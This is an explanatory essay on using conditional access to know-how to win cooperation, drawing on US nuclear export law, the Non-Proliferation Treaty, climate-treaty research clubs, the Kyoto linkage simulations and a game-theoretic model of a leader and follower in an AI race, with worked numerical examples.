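# Withholding know-how to draw outside developers into cooperation

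## What does withholding know-how to gain cooperation mean?

Withholding know-how to gain cooperation means refusing to share a valuable technique except with those who accept certain terms, in the hope that others will accept the terms to get the technique. For example, the United States lets its companies export nuclear reactors only to countries that have signed a cooperation agreement with it, and a country without nuclear weapons normally gets such an agreement only if it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to all its peaceful nuclear work.

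Governments have tried to gain cooperation by withholding nuclear assistance and encryption software, programmers have used software licences to do the same, and AI companies now restrict access to some of their strongest models. Withholding know-how could help AI safety because a developer with a lead might use it to bring rivals under common rules, though the rivals could refuse.

In the nuclear case, recipients must accept more than inspection. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a primer for the US Congress, describes the nine criteria in American law. The recipient accepts safeguards, which are inspection and accounting measures to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. It also promises not to use what it receives for any military purpose, and to ask for American consent before passing anything on. If it tests a bomb, the United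 States may demand its material and equipment back. Some experts want recipients to give up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel as well, since both can yield bomb material, but the law does not require this.

Terms are also open to bargaining. The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear agreement in July 2026 that does not oblige the Saudis to adopt the Additional Protocol, a stricter set of IAEA inspection powers aimed at undeclared activities. The Arms Control Association sharply criticises this omission in *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). Nour Eid explains in AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) that the substitute, a bilateral inspection arrangement, covers only installations under the deal. President Trump has insisted that nothing will go ahead unless Saudi Arabia joins the Abraham Accords, the agreements by which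 several Arab states normalised relations with Israel. That condition is not in the text and is unrelated to reactor safety or bombs. Eid, writing on December 3, expected the agreement to enter into force later that month.

### The holder, the outsider and four options

The holder is the developer, firm or state that has a technique and decides who may learn or use it. An outsider is an independent developer, firm or state that lacks the technique and has not yet accepted the holder's terms. Once the holder makes an offer, the outsider can join, which means accepting the terms and getting the technique. It can also reinvent the technique, get it from a rival supplier or a thief, or do without it.

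Rival suppliers matter a good deal in the reactor trade, because the conditions a holder of know-how can demand depend partly on what other sellers demand. Congress tightened the American terms in 1978, but in 2012 NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, found that most other suppliers asked only for what the looser guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting governments that coordinate their rules, require. It is easier to overlook that a country can also do without a reactor. A country that never wanted one has not meaningfully turned down an offer, and counting it as a refusal would make the offer look weaker than it was.

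An outsider can also accept the terms and learn what the holder will teach while keeping its own research programme running in case the holder cuts it off. It may need that programme to make use of what it learns. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that firms do original research partly to build skill and keep up with their field. Signing the terms is therefore poor evidence that an outsider has stopped reinventing the know-how, and a member that could soon manage alone has less to lose by breaking the terms.

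### Offers, denial and trade secrets

Conditional access means offering know-how, or its use, only to those who accept stated terms. Denial means withholding a technique to keep outsiders from having it, with no offer attached. Plenty of secrecy has neither purpose. For example, a company keeps a process to itself because the process earns money. Bostrom gives the standard economic reasoning that anyone can use an idea once it is out, so a firm with no market power cannot collect the value of what it discovers.

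Denial, ordinary commerce and conditional access can look the same from outside, because in each case the holder withholds its know-how. A workable test is to ask what an outsider could do to get access. If the answer is "nothing", the holder is practising denial. If a large enough payment would do, it is ordinary commerce. Access is conditional if the outsider could gain it by changing its conduct, for instance by admitting inspectors.

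One organisation can do several of these things in a single document. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) set out a conditional offer, under which suppliers should send listed items and related technology to a state without nuclear weapons only after that state has put all its peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The same guidelines also include denial, since suppliers should as far as practicable avoid transferring design and manufacturing technology for established enrichment methods, even to a state that meets every criterion. The group's companion rules on goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, the *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*, start from a denial purpose, averting proliferation, though they state that they are not intended to impede harmless cooperation.

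The difference between denial and conditional access matters when using history as evidence, because governments imposed most technology controls for denial. When a country that faced such a control went on to build the technology itself, denial failed to stop it and perhaps even spurred it on. But we cannot learn from the episode whether the country would have refused an offer, because nobody made one. Nor is a control that kept a technique scarce for decades evidence that conditional access works. Only cases that included an offer test the idea, and even then one has to ask whether the outsider would have accepted the terms anyway. That question is the hard part of judging whether conditions on nuclear help brought states under safeguards. Cases of pure denial can still help measure lead time, the interval between the holder getting a technique and outsiders getting an equivalent.

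The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contains something like an offer. In the text on UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them (Article II) and accept safeguards (Article III). Article IV gives all parties a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. This right makes the promise of sharing more believable, but it leaves a state holding a technique with less to bargain with, because other parties can argue that they are already owed it.

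### Know-how, products and permission

Know-how is the knowledge needed to make or do something, as distinct from the finished product or permission to use it. If a nuclear cooperation agreement breaks down, the United States can demand its reactor fuel back, but not what foreign engineers have learned. To address this, American law extends the agreement's terms to any facility that a recipient builds with sensitive technology transferred under it, as Kerr and Nikitin record, but the United States can enforce those terms only if it finds the facility.

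By this standard, the case of the reactors and the inspectors is mostly about products. NRC's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a leaflet from the US nuclear regulator, describes one set of rules for nuclear equipment and material and another, run by the Department of Energy, for technology and assistance. Kerr and Nikitin add that nuclear-related information can go abroad without a cooperation agreement unless it is legally defined as restricted data. Similarly, the treaty's ban on unsafeguarded supply names material and equipment but not information, while the suppliers' guidelines also cover "related technology". *Pages 80-81 from FCO 177-1350* (2023), an archived letter about those guidelines, calls for a tighter definition of technology because specific information about listed equipment can matter more to a proliferator than the equipment itself. Applying evidence from reactor sales to techniques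 therefore requires some care.

A holder can also supply a product in a form that reveals little about how to make it. The suppliers' guidelines favour delivering an enrichment plant under conditions that prevent the recipient from replicating it. AI companies go further with structured access, letting others use a model under controls without handing it over. The holder can easily withdraw this access, so its leverage lasts as long as the outsider wants the service. But once it has shared know-how, the holder has little leverage left unless it keeps discovering things the outsider also wants.

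Some know-how is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice or personal contact and documents do not convey it. A thief who copies a blueprint may still be unable to run the plant. Nuclear suppliers distinguish technical data from technical assistance, which they define to include instruction, training, working knowledge and consulting. Tacit knowledge travels mainly with people, so a holder that guards its files but loses its engineers withholds little of its know-how. Bostrom names the movement of staff and interns as one of the ways ideas spread between AI laboratories.

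### What the holder might ask for

"Cooperation" loosely means what the outsider gives in return, which may be accepting inspection, as in the nuclear case, or following safety rules. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the word in roughly the second sense. It defines AI companies as cooperating when they maintain some acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and they can still compete hard over everything else. Its example from another industry is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American plant operators submit to inspections and share good practice.

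Pooling research requires more, because each party has to contribute something. The suppliers' guidelines allow it in multinational enrichment ventures, where partners may share with each other the enabling technology that they should avoid giving to ordinary customers.

The most demanding request is that the outsider give up a line of work. In *The IAEA Solution*, a formal model of technology races by Stafford and Trager, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. In 2018, OpenAI made a similar voluntary promise, quoted by Askell and her co-authors, to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. These requests differ so much in what the outsider must give up that a count of outsiders who "cooperated" means little on its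 own. A developer that admits inspectors, for example, can keep building what it was building before.

### The dispute over openness in AI

When Bostrom wrote, most leading AI developers published freely, and he asked whether they should continue as the technology approaches superintelligence. The main argument for withholding know-how is that sharing it makes the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them end up near the front. Suppose the leader has finished everything else and finds that making its system controllable will take another six months. It can take that time if it has a long lead, but if rivals are just behind, the delay may let a less careful developer overtake it. A safety measure that makes the system slower or less capable creates the same problem. Having more developers near the front also makes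 it more likely that at least one will go ahead regardless, and harder for all of them to agree not to.

A small model in Bostrom's notes, which Bostrom calls "too simple to be realistic", illustrates how secrecy widens the gaps between developers. Building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and researchers discover each one at a rate of *r* per researcher-year. After *y* years, a lone researcher has found any given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. For a team of *n*, the probability per idea is *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*). With five ideas, a rate of one per ten researcher-years, and ten years of work, the lone researcher has about a 10 percent chance of finding all five, and a team of three has about a 77 percent chance. If four of the five ideas are published, the chances rise to 63 and 95 percent, and the team's lead shrinks.

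One objection is that secrecy breeds distrust. Askell and her co-authors consider a developer who assigns probability *p* to a rival's cooperating (a different *p* from the one above). Cooperation is rational for that developer when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*, where *a* is its payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects on a cooperating rival, and *d* if both defect. If these payoffs are 3, 0, 2 and 1, the developer should cooperate only if *p* is above one half. If secrecy lowers its confidence from 60 to 40 percent, cooperating is no longer rational, even though the payoffs haven't changed. Distrust also reinforces itself, since a company that sees its rival's trust fall has reason to trust that rival less.

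This objection is strongest against secrecy about conduct. A holder can keep an algorithm secret and still let outsiders see its goals, plans and safety practices. Bostrom generally favours openness about goals and governance. Such openness won't remove all suspicion, because rivals may still fear that the holder means to keep the gains. Bostrom thinks developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race have less motive to put speed before safety.

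Secrecy also wastes effort, because separate laboratories duplicate each other's work. How much that matters depends on whether one wants AI to arrive sooner. Bostrom thinks openness has a fairly weak effect on the speed of AI development in the long run and gives more weight to how close the race is. That seems right if a few spare months at the end could decide whether a control method gets installed. But the argument assumes that the leader would use its lead to work on safety. Bostrom also compares more openness with less, and does not address conditional access. A lead that gives its owner time to slow down does not by itself give anyone else a reason to accept terms.

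The case for withholding applies to only some of what a laboratory knows. Bostrom regards openness about safety techniques as "unambiguously good", provided that it does not give away too much else. If a laboratory withheld safety know-how, the techniques that make a system less likely to cause harm, any outsider that refused its terms would build a more dangerous system. Capability know-how, the techniques that make a system more powerful, is therefore the natural thing to bargain with. Some techniques do both, and Bostrom's proviso applies to them but does not settle whether to share them.

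## When would an outsider rather join than reinvent?

An outsider that could reinvent a technique has reason to join only if the holder's terms would cost it less than reinvention. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose a technique is worth *V* a year to a company and will stay useful for *H* years. The company can join and use the technique at once, but the terms cost it *m* a year, because inspectors take up its staff's time, say, or safety rules slow down its products. It can instead reinvent the technique, which takes *T* years and costs *C*. Joining is worth (*V* − *m*)*H* to the company, and reinventing is worth *V*(*H* − *T*) − *C*. Joining is better when

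*mH* < *VT* + *C*.

The left side is the total cost of the terms. The right side is the cost of developing the technique alone, which is the value the company misses during development plus what it spends on the work.

Suppose a technique is worth $10 million a year to a company for ten years. If reinventing it takes two years and $15 million, the company loses $35 million, including $20 million from the delay, so it should accept terms that cost up to $3.5 million a year. If reinvention takes six months and $5 million, it should accept at most $1 million a year. The technique is worth the same in both cases, so to judge what to ask for, the holder also needs to know how soon the outsider could manage without it. The outsider will decide based on its own estimate, and a company that wrongly believes it can reinvent the technique in six months will turn down terms it ought to accept.

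The formula leaves out the options of doing without the technique and buying it elsewhere. If reinvention cost $90 million, more than the $80 million that eight years of use would bring in, the company would not attempt it. It would then accept any terms that cost less than the $10 million a year it would gain from the technique. But if a rival supplier offers the same technique on terms that cost $2 million a year, the holder can't ask for more than that, however hard reinvention is. Impatience has a smaller effect. Reinvention costs fall mostly at the start, while the terms cost the same every year, so a company that needs money soon will accept somewhat heavier terms.

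### When access might stop

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the holder cuts off the company's access after year five of the ten, and that the company must then reinvent the technique from scratch. If access lasts, joining brings in $100 million less ten years of terms. If it doesn't, the company gets five years of use, two years of nothing and three more years of use, worth $80 million in total, less $15 million for reinvention and five years of terms. The two outcomes average $82.5 million less 7.5 years of terms, against $65 million from reinventing at the outset. The highest cost of terms the company should accept falls from $3.5 million to about $2.3 million a year.

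A prudent company might join, build its own version during the first two years, and then leave. This brings in $85 million minus two years of terms, which is more than it would get by relying on the holder, even if the terms cost nothing. The company may be tempted to leave even if access is perfectly reliable. Once it can build its own version while a member, it will stay for all ten years only if the terms cost less than about $1.9 million a year, because above that the last eight years of terms cost more than the $15 million. A holder that wants lasting cooperation therefore has to ask for less than one that only wants companies to sign up. It could also forbid members to do their own research, but that is a heavy demand and hard to check.

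The table shows the most the holder's terms could cost the company, in millions of dollars a year, for it to still rely on the holder as long as access lasts.

| Situation | Reinvention takes 2 years and $15 million | Reinvention takes 6 months and $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable access | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| One-half chance of losing access after year five | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Reliable access, but the company can build its own version while a member | 1.9 | 0.5 |

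The risk of losing access matters most for a service or a technique that keeps improving, since the holder can't take back what the company has already learned.

Governments run the same risk when they rely on a foreign supplier. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant country, the "hegemon", that threatens to withdraw something it supplies unless the countries that need it meet its demands. The main example is financial services such as payment systems, and the hegemon may demand money, trade restrictions or political concessions. Its power over a foreign firm is the difference between what the firm earns with access and what it would earn without it, which corresponds to the $35 million in the illustration. No firm will accept demands that cost it more than that.

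Governments move first in this model. They can subsidise a home alternative or restrict the use of the hegemon's service. The hegemon then makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Because governments have already set their policies, it can demand all the extra value its service offers over the home alternative. A country that uses the service therefore ends up no better off than if it had relied on its own. It may even end up worse off, because payment systems improve as more people use them, so using the hegemon's system weakens the home one. In the simplest version of the model, each government bans the foreign service altogether and subsidises its own, so the hegemon's freedom to demand all the extra value leaves it with no leverage. Clayton and colleagues regard this as an extreme outcome.

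The hegemon does better if it can commit in advance to taking only a small share of what foreign firms earn. Other countries then keep using its service, and both they and the hegemon are better off than if every country had retreated to a home system. A holder of know-how could do the equivalent by fixing the terms of access, and the grounds for withdrawing it, before outsiders decide whether to build their own.

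A small rival can also take away much of the hegemon's power. Suppose the hegemon accounts for a share ω of what a country spends on imports of some service, and then withdraws. In the model, the effective price of those imports rises by a factor of (1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1)), where σ measures how easily buyers can switch between foreign suppliers. With the σ of 1.78 that Clayton and colleagues use for financial services, losing a supplier with a 90 percent share makes the imports about 19 times as expensive, compared with about 8 times for a supplier with an 80 percent share. These figures overstate the damage to the country, since it can also fall back on domestic services. Even an alternative that hardly anyone uses today may let a small or medium-sized country refuse the hegemon.

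A country can be safe without replacing its whole supply. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models a country that tries to coerce another only if it expects to win a concession. The target therefore needs to secure just enough of its supply to reduce the expected concession to zero, and it needs to secure less if it has a strong norm against giving in.

This makes dependence hard to observe. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) recounts the old argument that a country's dependence is determined by how well it could substitute if trade stopped. Most researchers have instead measured how much countries trade. The same mistake is easy to make with know-how, since a company may use the holder's technique every day and still be able to replace it in six months.

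These results may not fully apply here. The hegemon in the model of Clayton and colleagues takes as much as it can get, while a holder that asks only for inspections or safety rules may provoke less resistance. Some outsiders may welcome a safety rule if it also binds their competitors. They still have to believe that the holder won't ask for more once they have let their own research lapse. A government may also object to terms that its companies would accept, because each company ignores how its own choice affects the domestic alternative, while the government has to consider the combined effect of their choices.

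### Tying a research club to a treaty

All of this assumes that the holder would shut out an outsider that refused to join. Clayton and colleagues can assume this because their hegemon deals with firms one by one and loses nothing by excluding a single tiny firm. The holder may lose a good deal by excluding a large country, and a country that knows this may refuse, expecting the holder to back down.

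Economists have studied the problem mainly through climate treaties. A stable climate is a public good. Countries benefit from it whether or not they cut their own emissions, so each is tempted to free-ride on the others' cuts. The results of joint research can be a club good, which members share and can withhold from everyone else. Issue linkage ties the two together, so a country that leaves the treaty also loses the research. Carraro and Siniscalco (1995), in *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, model a climate agreement that benefits everyone but would collapse on its own, and show that linking it to a research agreement can sustain it.

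In another invented example, four countries each spend 5 on cutting emissions, and each country's cuts are worth 2 to each of the four. Every country gets 8 in benefits, for a net gain of 3. A country that stops cutting still gets 6 from the other three's cuts and spends nothing, so it leaves. If the countries also form a research club worth 4 to each member, a country that stays has a net gain of 7, while one that leaves loses the research and gets 6, so each country stays.

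Carraro and Marchiori (2003), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, define the two standard tests for such an agreement. It is profitable if each member does better than it would with no agreement, and stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The linked agreement among the four countries passes both. But suppose the country that leaves has good scientists, and without them the club is worth only 3 to each remaining member. If the other three go on cutting emissions regardless, each gets 4 in total by shutting out the country that left and 5 by letting it stay in the club, so they would rather let it stay. A country that foresees this can stop cutting emissions, keep its access to the research and get 10.

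Leaks weaken the threat as well. If a country that leaves can still get more than a quarter of the club's benefits, by reading published papers or hiring away staff, it gains by leaving even when the others shut it out. Carraro and Marchiori note that members' ability to keep research to themselves depends on whether they can patent it, and on how long and how broadly the patents apply. *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change* (Rubio, 2015) describes a later version of Carraro and Siniscalco's model in which nothing leaks to outsiders. That version includes a numerical example in which every country joins, but does not calculate how much they gain. Rubio's own model covers an agreement on research alone and allows for some leakage. In this model, full membership is stable if climate damage is severe enough to justify developing a technology that eliminates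 emissions, and if not too much of the research leaks out.

An agreement can attract many countries and still achieve little. Rubio cites the economist Scott Barrett's finding that research agreements can attract more members, but only when the agreement does not make all of them much better off. *Can a Focus on Breakthrough Technologies Improve the Performance of International Environmental Agreements?* (Hoel and de Zeeuw, 2009) shows one way this can happen. In one version of their model, the only stable coalition is the smallest one for which developing a new technology is worthwhile. Nobody leaves, because the project would collapse if anyone did, so the coalition needs no threat of exclusion to keep its members. But a coalition only just large enough to break even gains very little. Hoel and de Zeeuw get a better result when countries acting separately would also have developed the technology,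 because a coalition then has to improve on that outcome to be worth forming.

Countries might also decline to link the issues. Linkage can bring more countries into the climate treaty, but those that want the research without the emission cuts may leave the research club as a result. Carraro and Marchiori therefore treat linkage as a choice that all countries must agree to before negotiations begin. A country that expects to benefit from the research either way has little reason to agree. Tol, Lise and colleagues, in *Technology Development and Diffusion and Incentives to Abate Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, similarly find that countries would rather cooperate on technology and not on emissions.

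### Could exclusion have brought the United States back to Kyoto?

In March 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States was withdrawing from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries. Buchner, Carraro and colleagues (2002), in *Back to Kyoto?*, asked whether the European Union, Japan and Russia could have brought the United States back by making cooperation on research conditional on cutting emissions.

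They used a computer model of the world economy and climate, adapted from one by the economist William Nordhaus. It divides the world into six regions: the United States, the European Union, Japan, the former Soviet Union, China and the rest of the world. Each region chooses how much to invest, how much to spend on research and, unless it has accepted a Kyoto target, how far to cut its emissions. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes the economy more productive and lowers emissions per unit of output. Some of this knowledge spreads to every region. A parameter, β, sets how much extra knowledge the members of a research club get from one another. They had no measurement of β, so they ran the model with six values from 0.10 to 1.50.

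They also chose assumptions that favour linkage. They ruled out international emissions trading, which makes the Kyoto targets cheaper to meet and would leave the United States with less need for new technology and the European Union, Japan and Russia with less to offer. They assumed that those three would keep to their own targets whatever the United States did, and that the targets would stay in force indefinitely.

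The linked agreement then had to pass three tests. It had to be profitable, meaning that all four parties were better off than they were at the time, with the United States outside the treaty and nobody sharing research. It had to be stable, meaning that the United States would do worse by leaving if it lost the research as a result, and that the other three would prefer staying in the research club to leaving it. Finally, the threat to withhold research had to be credible. If the United States refused to cut its emissions, the European Union, Japan and Russia each had to be better off shutting it out of the research than sharing with it anyway.

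Buchner and colleagues measured each region's welfare by its total consumption from 1990 to either 2010 or 2050, giving less weight to later years. The results on profitability and stability are the same for both periods. At every value of β, the European Union, Japan and Russia prefer to stay in the research club.

| Members-only knowledge (β) | All four better off than at the time? | United States worse off if it leaves and loses the research? | Threat credible to 2010? | Threat credible to 2050? |
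|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | No | No | No | No |
| 0.20 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.33 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 0.66 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1.00 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 1.50 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The United States is the hardest party to satisfy because it is the only one that has to start paying for emission cuts. It also does a lot of research, so it gives the others more than it gets back. It gains from the deal only when β is at least 0.66, and at 0.66 it gains less than 0.1 percent of its consumption up to 2010. It would do better still by sharing research without cutting emissions, so the others need a threat to get it to make the cuts.

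That threat passes every test only at a β of 0.66, and only up to 2010. Over the period to 2050 it is never credible, because the European Union would always rather keep sharing. Buchner and colleagues explain that in their model the three parties gain more from joint research than from American emission cuts, so they give up the cuts if they have to lose one of the two. The authors therefore found little support for linkage as a way to bring the United States back.

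A threat can fail even if carrying it out would harm the threatening party only slightly. With β at 0.66 and the period running to 2050, shutting the United States out of the research lowers its consumption by about 1.2 percent compared with sharing research while free-riding on emissions, and lowers the European Union's by about 0.16 percent. Although the United States would lose far more, the threat fails the paper's test because, once the United States has refused, the European Union would lose by carrying it out and gain nothing in return.

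The short-run results deserve less weight. The threat is credible when β is 0.20 or 0.66 but not when it is 0.33, and Buchner and colleagues don't explain why. Japan's welfare under exclusion also jumps up and down as β rises, although more shared knowledge ought to help it. This may come from how the computer solved the model. One long-run figure for Japan and one for Russia also differ between tables in the paper, but this doesn't affect the conclusion, since the European Union fails the test at every value of β. Buchner and colleagues ask readers to treat the results cautiously. They wanted to identify mechanisms rather than make exact predictions, and they recommend repeating the exercise with other models.

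Later simulations differ on whether technology agreements help. Rubio lists three that showed positive effects on membership, including one that Buchner and Carraro published in 2004, and two with more pessimistic results.

Buchner and colleagues also tested what would happen if the industrialised countries shared research and dropped the emission targets. Every member of the club gains, and none wants to leave once β reaches 0.20. But global emissions are about 13 percent higher in 2010, and almost 50 percent higher in 2050, than if the European Union, Japan and Russia had kept to their Kyoto targets without any research club, because shared knowledge speeds up economic growth more than it makes economies cleaner. If every country joins the research club, the increase is smaller, about 2 percent in 2010 and 10 percent in 2050. The comparison is severe, since it sets a world with no targets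 against one in which three regions keep theirs for four decades. Still, it shows that a holder that shares a powerful technique without conditions may worsen the problem those conditions were meant to solve.

### Which outsiders can a holder afford to exclude?

In *Technology Diffusion and the Stability of Climate Coalitions*, Tol, Lise and van der Zwaan (2000) also found that losing access to technology discourages free-riding, but less strongly than the Kyoto simulation suggests. In their model, countries learn by doing, so the more they cut emissions, the cheaper further cuts become. A coalition can keep what it learns to itself, for instance through patents that discriminate against non-members. A country that leaves then faces higher costs, so it has less reason to free-ride. But they add that this deters free-riding "only a little bit", because the lost technology is worth little compared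 with what a country saves by free-riding.

Whether an outsider joins depends partly on the kind of technology withheld. The techniques in this model only make it cheaper to cut emissions, so they are of little use to a country that plans to cut very little. The knowledge in the Kyoto simulation makes the whole economy more productive, so losing it hurts even a country that doesn't care about the climate. For AI, this is a further reason to bargain with capability know-how, since a developer with little interest in safety would lose little by going without safety techniques.

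The two studies largely agree on credibility. Tol and colleagues expect an excluded country to retaliate by withholding its own technology, which would hurt the coalition. Exclusion may also lead the outsider to cut its emissions less, because it would lack the cheaper methods. They conclude that exclusion would hurt a deserter but that the coalition would not want to carry it out.

Tol and colleagues argue that threatening to exclude a deserter works better when the deserter is small compared with the coalition, because the coalition then loses less by carrying out the threat. They acknowledge that a small country also gains relatively more from free-riding, so size doesn't determine whether it will stay. The threat also becomes more believable as the coalition's stock of knowledge grows relative to the deserter's. A holder that is well ahead can therefore make a more believable threat,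 since it has less to fear from retaliation than the members of a research club, who all learn from one another. A climate coalition trying to win back the United States was in a much weaker position because the United States had a large research budget.

A holder with a large lead can still lose by excluding an outsider, because it may give up the outsider's payments or drive it to a rival supplier. The holder may mainly want the most capable outsider to follow safety rules, but that outsider is also the most likely to have research worth sharing and the means to reinvent the technique. So when cooperation would be most valuable, the outsider may have the best alternatives and the least reason to believe the threat to exclude it.

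One remedy is to make exclusion automatic. Tol and colleagues find that linkage helps only if a country that abandons the treaty loses the technology without anyone having to decide to punish it. American law does something like this for reactor exports by writing the conditions into statute. However, an automatic rule obliges the holder to cut off even an outsider whose research it badly needs. A holder may also accept the loss from excluding an outsider to keep its threat believable if it expects to bargain with that outsider again, or with others who are watching.

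## Can a leader trade know-how for restraint and keep the bargain?

An outsider that gives up its own research in exchange for a holder's know-how has to trust the holder to keep sharing. No court enforces such a bargain between states, so it lasts only while each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary 2022 working paper by Stafford and Trager, models this kind of bargain between two states developing AI. Each state decides every period whether to keep the bargain, whereas the company in the earlier calculations decided only once whether to join.

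### How the race and the bargain work

Each state has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in whole discoveries. The leader (the holder) starts *G* discoveries ahead of the follower. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research produces a discovery with probability ν, so a lucky follower can catch up even if both states do the same amount of research. With probability φ, research also causes a failure, such as an accident with a newly deployed system or misuse of it. A failure lowers both states' payoffs by λ, whichever state caused it.

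A discovery yields a benefit of α in every later period. If only one state has the discovery, it gets the full benefit, and if both have it, each gets half. Sharing a discovery therefore transfers α/2 per period from the leader to the follower.

At some point a discovery will lead to a decisive technology, which the paper calls transformative AI. Neither state knows how much knowledge this takes. Each discovery that goes beyond what anyone knew before has a probability θ of leading to the technology and ending the race. In every later period, the winner gains τ and the other state loses κ.

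Under the bargain, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap stays at *G*. The leader doesn't have to share anything for the final discovery, which brings the decisive technology. If the leader ever fails to share, or the follower does any research, the bargain ends for good and the states go back to racing. Game theorists call this kind of threat a grim trigger.

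Both sides can gain from this bargain. Only one state pays for research, and Gallini and Winter (1985), in *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, count a similar saving, the elimination of inefficient research spending, among the gains from ordinary licensing. Failures also fall by half, because the follower receives only discoveries that the leader has already tried out. But the bargain does not restrain the leader, which keeps working towards the decisive technology and is now certain to get there first.

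### A worked example

The paper's main example uses a discount factor of 0.95, so a state values a payoff next period at 95 percent of the same payoff now. At that rate, receiving 1 in every future period is worth 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19 today. The chance of a discovery is 0.4 a period, and a new discovery has a 0.1 chance of being the decisive one, so under the bargain the decisive technology takes 25 periods on average. Each state that does research causes failures that lower both states' payoffs by an expected 0.25 a period. A discovery is worth 0.9 a period. The prize for winning is 1 a period and the loss from losing is 4 a period, so winning is worth 19 today and losing is worth −76.

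*The IAEA Solution* plots how much each side gains or loses by cooperating. One can reconstruct the underlying values from the model's rules. Take the follower. In each period of the bargain, it expects to lose 0.25 to the leader's failures. There is a 0.4 chance that the leader makes a discovery. Nine times out of ten this is an ordinary one, and the follower receives older knowledge worth 0.45 a period, or 8.55 in total. One time in ten it is the decisive one, and the follower loses 76. The bargain is therefore worth

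(−0.25 + 0.4 × (0.9 × 8.55 − 0.1 × 76)) / (1 − 0.95 × 0.96) ≈ −2.4

to the follower, where 0.96 is the chance that the race continues for another period. What the follower learns almost exactly makes up for the expected cost of the leader's victory.

The value of racing depends on the gap. The table gives the value of the follower's position at the start of a period, and of the leader's just after it makes an ordinary discovery and must decide whether to share. These values exclude the benefits of knowledge the states had before.

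| Gap | Follower's chance of winning a race | Follower: keep bargain / race | Leader: share / refuse and race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 / 1.7 | 43.9 / 40.8 | Follower breaks the bargain |
| 2 | 24% | −2.4 / −4.7 | 43.9 / 43.1 | Both keep it |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 / −8.2 | 43.9 / 44.4 | Leader breaks it |
| 4 | 12% | −2.4 / −10.2 | 43.9 / 45.1 | Leader breaks it |

At a gap of 1, the follower has about a one-in-three chance of winning, which is worth the cost of research. At a gap of 2, it would rather take the leader's offer, even though it expects to end up slightly worse off than if all AI research had stopped.

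The leader, by contrast, is more tempted to break the bargain when its lead is larger. Refusing to share a discovery saves it 8.55 immediately, but it then faces a rival that causes failures, catches up on knowledge only the leader had, and might win. At a gap of 2, these drawbacks just outweigh the saving, so the leader keeps sharing, but at a gap of 3 it is safe enough to accept them and refuse.

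At a gap of 2 the leader gains only 0.8 by sharing, out of about 44, so a slightly different estimate of the failure rate or the prize could make sharing worse than not sharing. The example shows that the two sides' requirements pull in opposite directions and may barely overlap, but it is not advice to aim for a gap of exactly two discoveries.

Now suppose the loss from coming second is 1 per period instead of 4. The follower has less to fear from the leader's victory and accepts the bargain at every gap. Even at a gap of 1, the bargain is worth 23.5 to it, while racing is worth only 21.0. But the leader also has less to fear. At a gap of 1, it gets 43.9 by sharing and about 45.1 by refusing, and the advantage of refusing grows as the gap widens. So the leader never shares, and both states race even though the follower would have stopped in exchange for the know-how.

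High stakes can therefore make a bargain possible, because they give the leader a reason to trade know-how for certainty. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, since the gap between the states must be neither too small nor too large. Under their second proposition, the effect occurs if discoveries come quickly enough, each has a low enough chance of being the decisive one, the stakes of the race are high enough, and the ordinary benefit of a discovery lies in a middle range. Outside the right range of gaps, the states race until one wins. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the proposition rests partly on numerical computation.

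*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of AI treaties enforced through computer hardware, also argues that a state far enough ahead may refuse to join, but it puts less weight on the size of the lead. A state with an 80 percent chance of winning the race might still join if it thinks the race is dangerous enough, and the weaker state can offer concessions to persuade it.

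The follower must also convince the leader that it will keep its promise of restraint, a problem the model leaves out because both states know each other's payoffs. Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes a different "Goldilocks zone" for countries that use nuclear programmes to win concessions from the United States. A country needs enough capability to make its threat serious, but every step towards a bomb makes its promise of restraint harder to believe.

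### When does a large gap prevent a race?

In the model, a follower that is far behind gives up only if ordinary discoveries aren't worth much. It has almost no chance of winning, but it can still profit from rediscovering what the leader knows. With the example's other numbers, a period of research brings this follower 0.4 × (α/2) × 19 = 3.8α on average and costs it 1.25, including the failures it causes. If α is below about 0.33, a follower that is far enough behind drops out by itself, and the leader shares nothing.

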